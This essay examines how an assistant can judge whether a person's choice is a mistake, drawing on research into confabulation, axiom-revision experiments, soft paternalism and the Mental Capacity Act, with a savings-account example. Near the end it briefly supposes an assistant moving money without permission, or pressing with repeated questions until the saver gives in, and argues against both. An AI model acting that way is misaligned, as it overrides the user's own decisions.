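### People who seem to have run out of reasons

Someone who goes on defending a choice after losing every argument for it can look irrational. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed students about stories designed to put them in this position. In the most famous one, a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said it was wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage. The interviewer replied that the story ruled these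 out. Many students then said they couldn't explain why but still thought it was wrong.

Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and made it part of his case that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards.

In 2015, Royzman and colleagues checked whether people had accepted the story, and found that many didn't believe the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm. Others thought that incest was wrong whether or not it hurt anybody, which is a reason that can't be rebutted by showing that nobody was hurt. Once the researchers accounted for both groups, few people were left who had no reason. Participants had seemed dumbfounded largely because the interviewer had disallowed reasons they still believed.

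An assistant can easily do the same. It asks, "Suppose you could withdraw on any day, would you move the money?" The saver says no and can't say why. If saver A fully accepted the supposition, with the chance of a lock-up falling from 0.9 to 0.1, A would refuse with probability 0.08. If A only half believed it and put the chance at 0.5, moving would be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 units, and A would refuse with probability 0.38. That makes A about five times as likely to refuse, though what A wants hasn't changed. Before treating the refusal as a sign of a deeper preference or of stubbornness, the assistant should ask, "Do you think the account would really work that way?"

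### Other ways to find the reason

The simplest alternative to asking "why" is to have the person think aloud while choosing. The assistant puts the two accounts side by side and asks the saver to say whatever comes to mind as they read. It doesn't ask for explanations, because people tend to invent them. If the saver says "twelve months, no, hang on, that's the other one", the assistant has seen a misreading that the saver would probably never have reported later. Thinking aloud works less well for inertia, because a saver who leaves money where it is may never sit down to decide. People also talk differently when they know someone is listening.

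The assistant can also ask about a concrete past case. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe their own mental processes, but accept that people know a great deal about their own history, plans and feelings. "When did you last need money in a hurry?" draws on that kind of knowledge. The saver might remember having to pay £3,000 within days when the boiler broke two winters ago. This suggests a reason for wanting quick access to savings, and that quick access to £3,000 might be enough. A vivid memory isn't necessarily the cause of the choice, so the assistant should treat it as a possible explanation to check.

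The assistant can also change one feature at a time and see how the choices change, which is how researchers found the real effects in the job-applicant study. Suppose the saver has said that access is what matters. The assistant describes four accounts that pay the same interest and asks the saver to score each out of ten.

| | Withdrawals on any day | Thirty days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Local bank | 9 | 8 |
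| National bank | 5 | 4 |

Averaged over the other feature, the local bank adds 4 points to the saver's score and daily withdrawals add 1. The saver may have confabulated their reason, or by "access" they may have meant a branch within walking distance. Asking them to score a fifth description, of a national bank with a branch on their street, would help show which explanation is right. The saver risks nothing by scoring imaginary accounts, so the assistant should trust these scores less than a real transfer.

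To find out whether a saver has a settled preference, the assistant can repeat the question later, in different words and with the options in a different order. A saver with a non-attitude will tend to give different answers, though an answer may also change because the saver's life has changed. A consistent answer doesn't prove that the assistant has understood it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. Asking can also create the consistency. Wu cites a follow-up to the face study in which people's preferences after a swap carried over into later choices, so a saver who invented a reason when first asked may later choose in line with it.

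The most direct test of a stated reason is whether it predicts new choices. The assistant takes, say, 20 pairs of accounts and writes down which one in each pair the saver should choose if "access" is the reason, then asks the saver to choose. If the reason had no connection to the choices, the predictions would still match at least 12 of them about a quarter of the time, so 12 matches are weak evidence. They would match at least 16 less than 1% of the time.

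Nisbett and Wilson would also have the assistant check how well it can predict the saver's choices from the reason other people would guess. If strangers guess "access" too, and both reasons predict 16 choices correctly, the saver's answer is accurate, but the assistant could have assumed it without asking. If the saver says "the local bank", strangers say "access", and the saver's reason predicts better, the saver knows something about their own choice that outsiders don't.

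All of this takes more of the saver's time than a single question. With £600 a year at stake, showing four accounts might be worth the time, but showing twenty pairs probably wouldn't be unless the saver was about to do something irreversible.

### What "I don't know" is worth

People often get things right without knowing how. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who can instantly name their mother's maiden name but, when asked how they came up with it, can only say that it just came to them. They also describe an experiment by Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, people usually found the solution, making a pendulum, within 45 seconds. They typically explained it by saying, "It just dawned on me."

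As with silence, "I don't know" is evidence of a mistake only if mistaken savers say it more often than others do. To raise the chance of a mistake from 0.6 to 0.9, mistaken savers would have to say it six times as often as others. The face study does not suggest such a gap, since people were no more likely to fail to give a reason when explaining a choice they had never made than when explaining a real one.

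In the savings account example, an answer of "I don't know" may make a false belief less likely. Someone who thinks the new bank would hold their money for a year can usually say so. Loyalty is harder to put into words, and someone who has never compared the accounts has the least to say. In the table, we give that last group a prior of 0.1, scale down the earlier priors so that the total is still 1, and invent the likelihoods.

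| Explanation | Prior | Chance of "I don't know" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the lock-up | 0.540 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Preference for the local bank | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Assistant's facts wrong | 0.135 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Never compared the accounts | 0.100 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The probability of a false belief falls from 0.54 to 0.30, and the most likely explanation is now that the saver has never thought about switching accounts. Such a saver may well be earning less interest than they would like. But they might compare the two accounts and decide to stay, and until they have compared them, they haven't made a considered choice that the assistant could call a mistake.

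## Letting the person reconsider, and when to call the choice a mistake

The assistant can show both sets of terms to the saver who has never compared the accounts and let them choose again. If the saver moves the £20,000 and stays happy with the move, they have decided for themselves that the old choice didn't serve them.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa built a general account of rationality on this idea in 2010. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes his approach as making people aware of what their choices imply and seeing whether they want to change them. People who revise a choice regard the original as irrational, but a choice is rational for those who stand by it, even if somebody else would be embarrassed by it. An assistant can use the same test and call a choice a mistake if the person would change it after seeing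 the relevant fact or conflict.

The best-known case involves Leonard Savage, whose theory describes how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Savage later laid the gambles out as 100 numbered lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
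| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks in each pair, and on the other eleven tickets the two pairs are identical. By his sure-thing principle, an outcome that is the same either way shouldn't affect the choice, so he should have picked 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

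Savage knew all the numbers from the start, so he had no false belief to correct. He discovered a conflict between a principle and a choice. A saver can have the same problem. Suppose the saver told the assistant in March, "Always use the best rate that lets me withdraw on any day", knows that the 4% account allows this, and still keeps the money at 1%. The saver might equally want to change the account or the instruction. The experiments below are about such conflicts, so they are only indirect evidence about saver A, who is missing a fact.

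### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, on six axioms, which are rules that theories of rational choice expect people to obey. If A, B and C are lotteries, the axioms are:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are on offer.
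- **First-order stochastic dominance.** If A gives you at least as good a chance as B of winning more than any sum you care to name, and a better chance for some sums, you pick A.
- **Transitivity.** If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C.
- **Independence.** If you pick A over B, you also pick a some-chance-of-A, otherwise-C gamble over the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Branch independence.** If two gambles have a part in common, swapping that part for another common part doesn't change your pick.
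- **Consistency.** If you pick A over B, you pick A again when the same choice comes back.

The experiment had three stages.

1. People saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether they wanted the rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked lotteries on which people tend to break the axioms.
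3. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had asked for, the screen put the rule and the choices side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any decision, original or revised, could determine what a person earned, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

One conflict involved a 20% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $6. Some people preferred the $6 lottery when these were the only two options, but preferred the $10 lottery once the researchers added a third, a 20% chance of $7. Hardly anyone wants the third option, because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize than the $10 lottery, but it makes the $10 lottery look good.

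The researchers also offered six "control axioms", which reverse the conclusion of each real one. Under the control for transitivity, if you pick A over B and B over C, you pick C over A. There is no good reason to want such a rule. People who were agreeing with everything, or handing over decisions to save effort, would have asked for the control axioms too.

Between 82% and 90% of people asked for each real axiom, and between 5% and 15% asked for each control. Asking for an axiom didn't help people follow it, as they broke the axioms they had asked for 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. The table shows what they did about the conflicts. The rows don't always add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few people did both, or changed their choices but still broke the axiom.

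| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
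| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices by the person's own standard, and the 13% as mistaken endorsements of a rule. They also ask whether an adviser could improve somebody's retirement account by enforcing such rules. Their results give a reason not to do this automatically. An assistant that "corrected" all 468 conflicts because people had asked for the rule would have matched what they went on to do in 218 cases and departed from it in the other 250.

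People who left a conflict alone may value a rule in general but make exceptions to it. They may also have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where choosing for yourself cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

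Some people probably didn't see the problem. One pair of lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix looks like this:

| | Best prize | Middle prize | Smallest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 61% chance of $11 | 18% chance of $10.25 | 21% chance of $1 |
| Lottery B | 80% chance of $11 | 19% chance of $2 | 1% chance of $1 |

B is better by the dominance rule, but A looks better if you compare the middle prizes. Of the 48 people who had asked for the rule and then chose A, 26 kept both the rule and their choice, 11 dropped the rule and 10 changed their choice. It is hard to think of a good reason to prefer A. On Gilboa's account, someone who keeps a choice because they didn't understand the explanation still counts as rational, so an assistant should check that the saver has understood it before treating an unchanged choice as considered.

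### Repeating the experiment

The difference between real and control axioms was less clear when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its control. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and 31% of conflicts with the control. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom more often (36%) than they dropped it (17%), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often. So changing a choice to fit a rule isn't always a sign of careful thought.

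Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis gave more weight to axioms with more questions and treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. Bayle and colleagues corrected for these problems where they could. Overall, people still changed their choices more often for real axioms than for controls, but the difference was significant for only two individual axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

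Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four as mistakes. This seems too strong for consistency. People fixed 79% of their conflicts with consistency by changing their choices, and the comparison is weak because there were only seven conflicts with the control. They themselves say that consistency needs a larger sample.

They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, only on irrelevant alternatives. The table shows its results next to those from the original laboratory experiment, with revisions measured the same way.

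| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Asked for the control | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of violations people fixed, axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations people fixed, control | 17% | 7% |

People again revised their choices more often for the axiom than for the control, but much less often than in the laboratory. About half also asked for a rule that reverses their own preferences, so many probably weren't paying attention or didn't understand the diagram. Someone checking their savings on a phone is likely to behave more like these people than like students in a laboratory, so a designer shouldn't read much into a single tap on "keep my choice".

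### Counting the people who never wanted the rule

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They tested 237 people in Bonn on dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, and made several changes:

- They left out the control axioms, because a plausible rule looks even better next to a silly one.
- They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule.
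- In the last stage, everyone reviewed every axiom and all the choices related to it, whether or not there was a conflict.
- They used lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly".

For example, people chose between these two lotteries, where one random draw decided the column for both.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
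| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

X is better by the dominance rule. Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but X has a 42% chance of €9 and Y only 38%. However, anyone who picks X might end up in the last column with nothing and know that they could have had €30 with Y. Someone who hates that regret could sensibly choose Y, much as saver B sensibly avoids a small chance of a lock-up.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom pairs fitted one of these descriptions. Of those, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Most of the rest involved no violation.

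The two studies partly disagree because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for an axiom and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues limited their data to people who had asked for the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, people who had asked for the axiom |
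|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

The way Herweg and colleagues presented the lotteries seems to matter less. In another test with 112 people, they used Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer layout, which doesn't show which outcomes occur together. Nobody broke the dominance rule, because the layout made the better lottery obvious. But the intentional share for the other three axioms was still between 71% and 87%.

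But this way of counting has its own bias, because a person had to go back and change something to count as having made a mistake. If someone rejects an axiom at the start, breaks it, and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional, though the person may just have been bored. They point out that in 29% of the intentional cases people did change their minds about the axiom. In the other 71%, doing nothing would have led to the same classification.

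An assistant should find out whether a saver has a particular aim before judging their choices by it. A saver who asked for the best rate but chose an account with a lower one may want help. If the saver never cared much about the rate, choosing that account isn't evidence of a mistake.

### Giving people an argument

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict between two of their own decisions, but researchers can also argue with people about their choices. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people choices like the ones Allais had given Savage, then showed them arguments about the sure-thing principle. Most violations of the principle persisted. Because the choices were hypothetical, researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test online with 147 people and real money.

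Each person in Osnabrück made both choices, read an argument against what they had done, and then chose again. People who had broken the principle read Savage's case for following it, and people who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it.

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 32 (53%) |
| Followed the principle (87 people) | Against the principle | 33 (38%) |

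The switches almost cancelled out, with 61 people breaking the principle afterward compared with 60 before. It is more plausible that some people found both arguments convincing and had no firm view than that everyone who switched had made a mistake. If changing your mind after an argument proved that you had made a mistake, 38% of the people who had followed the principle and 53% of those who had broken it would have been mistaken.

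An assistant should therefore treat a revision after a new fact as stronger evidence that the first choice was a mistake than a revision after an argument. When the assistant tells saver A, "The terms allow withdrawals on any day," it corrects something A had wrong. If saver B moves the money after hearing "You shouldn't let a small risk cost you £600 a year," B has learned nothing new, and the move shows only that B is open to persuasion.

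### Reconsidering retirement choices

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same two investments appeared in one question as a series of chance events and in another with the overall probabilities already worked out. Among students who took part twice, 26% initially answered the two questions differently.

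The researchers then showed students both answers and asked whether it made sense to give the same answer or different ones. Students could change one answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure. By the end, inconsistent answers had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

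One exception was the axiom that people shouldn't judge an outcome against something else that might have happened. Students kept breaking it just as often after several chances to reconsider. This fits Herweg and colleagues' point about regret, since people may care about what might have been even after thinking it over.

These results look more like Nielsen and Rehbeck's than Herweg and colleagues', probably in part because of the design. Benjamin and colleagues broke the difficult independence axiom into simpler parts, so students could see what each one required. They also trained the students in probability and gave them more than one chance to revise. But no money depended on the answers, so the students had little to lose by being consistent.

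It is useful for an assistant to ask again later too. If the saver decides to move after hearing the true chance of a lock-up, saver A becomes about five times as likely as saver B. If the assistant asks again a week later and the saver still wants to move, the ratio rises to about 26 to 1, provided the second answer is a fresh decision and not just a repeat of the first. With £20,000 at stake, asking for a second confirmation seems worthwhile.

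### Revising to please whoever is asking

In all these experiments, people may change a choice because they think the researcher wants them to. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of every method that explains to people how their choices break an axiom. The same could happen with an assistant, especially if it belongs to a bank that wants the saver's money.

Nielsen and Rehbeck give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. The screen didn't suggest which side of the conflict to change, and people could leave both sides alone. Each person had asked for the rule on the screen, so people were in effect taking their own advice. Few people wanted the control axioms, although the researchers presented them in the same way.

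The controls show that people weren't agreeing with everything, but the controls can't rule out a wish to look sensible. Someone who wants to impress a researcher will ask for transitivity and turn down its opposite. The wording also wasn't entirely neutral. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, the instructions for reading the diagrams included this comment on an example rule: "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule." The example wasn't one of the six rules, but the comment told people what a good rule looks like. Herweg and colleagues also object that Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens told people their choices were inconsistent with the rule. Herweg and colleagues' own screens showed only what the person had chosen and what the "choice assistant" would have picked.

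Benjamin and colleagues used a placebo to test whether students would change their answers merely because they were offered the chance. About half the time, they made this offer for answers that were already consistent. Students who took part twice revised 46.0% of their inconsistent answers but only 1.9% of their consistent ones, so the offer alone didn't explain the changes. The placebo doesn't measure the pressure people feel when somebody points out an inconsistency, because the consistent answers contained none.

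If people in the Osnabrück experiment had switched only to obey, they should have switched equally often whichever argument they read. Instead, they switched more often after reading Savage's argument than after Allais's. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the argument against their choice. These results suggest that obedience wasn't the main reason people switched, although some may still have felt a little pressure.

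A savings assistant can use most of these safeguards. For the saver with the March instruction, it could write: "In March you asked for the best rate that lets you withdraw on any day. This account pays 1%, and another that fits your request pays 4%. Would you like to change the account, change the instruction, or leave both?" The buttons should be the same size, and none should be preselected.

The assistant can also send a placebo, which is a similar message to savers whose accounts already fit their instructions. Suppose 10% of them change something, compared with 40% of savers with a real conflict. Then up to a quarter of the changes in the second group may come from the message rather than the conflict. If 35% of the placebo group change something, the designer should rewrite the message before calling anyone's choice a mistake.

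### Pausing to check that the person knows

If the saver is about to do something that looks harmful, the assistant has to decide whether it may interfere while it finds out why. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a similar case, in which someone starts to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. Mill thinks we may grab them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what you desire and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

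Mill allows us to stop someone only in narrow circumstances. If the bridge is only risky, he says, nobody but the person can judge whether crossing is worth it, so we should warn them and let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or distracted to think.

Later philosophers, especially Joel Feinberg, developed this into soft paternalism. On this view, we may stop someone long enough to find out whether they know what they are doing and are acting freely. If so, we have to let them go ahead. Hard paternalism allows us to stop them even then, for their own good.

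An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. Suppose the saver said last month that they are buying a house in the spring, and now tells the assistant to put the £20,000 into an account that pays 4% but allows no withdrawals for a year. The assistant can hold the transfer and ask, "Did you know you couldn't withdraw this until next October?" A day's delay costs the saver about £1.64 in extra interest, while a wrong transfer could stop them from buying the house. If the saver says, "Yes, my parents are lending me the deposit", the assistant should make the transfer straight away.

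Leaving money at 1% is different, because nothing irreversible is about to happen and the assistant has no action to pause. Moving the money without permission would go well beyond turning someone back from a bridge, since the assistant would also be deciding what the person does instead.

Soft paternalism can be abused if whoever controls the pause also decides what counts as knowing the facts. An assistant could keep asking until the saver gave in, and call each delay a check. It could also reason that anyone who turns down £600 a year must have misunderstood the terms, which would leave the saver no way to prove they had understood except by agreeing.

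In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 has a rule against that kind of reasoning. The Act covers people who may be unable to make a particular decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anyone assessing them must assume they have capacity unless a lack of it is established, and can't treat them as unable to decide "merely because" they make an unwise decision. People have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The assessor must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't.

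The word "merely" allows an unwise decision to be a reason to look more closely at the person's capacity. The Act's code of practice says there may be cause for concern if someone repeatedly makes unwise decisions that put them at serious risk, or makes one that is obviously irrational or out of character. But the evidence of incapacity has to concern the person's ability to decide.

An assistant isn't qualified to assess anyone's mental capacity, and capacity is a different question from whether a choice is a mistake. Saver A, for example, has full capacity but is wrong about the lock-up. The Act's reasoning still applies, though. A low interest rate is a good reason to ask about the account, but it doesn't prove that the saver's answer is wrong.

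### What to do with each answer

The word "mistake" fits best when the saver learns a fact, changes the choice because of it, and stands by the change. Even then, it describes that one choice, not the saver's general competence. An assistant that records the saver as "poor with money" will doubt their next unusual choice before hearing the reason.

A saver who accepts the fact and keeps the account hasn't made a mistake that the assistant can identify, even if they don't give a reason. They may want to drop the March instruction, or to keep it and make an exception. The assistant should ask which, so that it doesn't report the same conflict every month. It can also work out when to raise the question again. For saver B, staying is worth 1.5 units more than moving, or £300 a year, so the two options would be equal if the other account paid 5.5%.

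The hardest case is when the person rejects a well-supported fact. Suppose the saver reads the clause that allows withdrawals and says, "Banks always find a way round that." The assistant may be 92% sure that the saver is wrong about the account, but it can find out what they would do if they believed the clause only by asking them to imagine it. The saver may also be expressing a distrust of banks that one clause in a bank's own document won't dispel. The assistant can record the belief as probably false without recording the choice as a mistake.

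| What the saver does | What the assistant should record | What it may do | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the fact and revises the choice | The old choice, the fact that changed it, the new choice and the date. The old choice was a mistake by the saver's own standard | Carry out the new choice after a second confirmation, and keep it reversible for as long as possible | The saver changes back, says they felt pushed, or the terms change |
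| Corrects the assistant | An error in the assistant's own facts, with the source of the correction. No mistake by the saver | Fix the record, tell the saver, and recheck advice to other people that relied on it | The terms change again, or the correction turns out to rest on an old document |
| Accepts the fact and keeps the choice | A considered choice, with the reason if the saver gave one, and any change to earlier instructions | Leave the money where it is and stop raising the subject | The other rate reaches the break-even point, the saver's life changes, or the saver asks |
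| Rejects a well-supported fact | Both views, the evidence for each, and how likely the belief is to be false. No verdict on the choice | Offer the source or a small test withdrawal once, then leave the money where it is | New evidence, a test result, or an irreversible step that depends on the disputed fact |
| Declines to answer | "No answer", with the earlier probabilities unchanged. Neither a preference nor a mistake | Do what it would have done without asking, and make the fact available without requiring a reply | The saver brings it up or opens the transfer page, or the rate or terms change |
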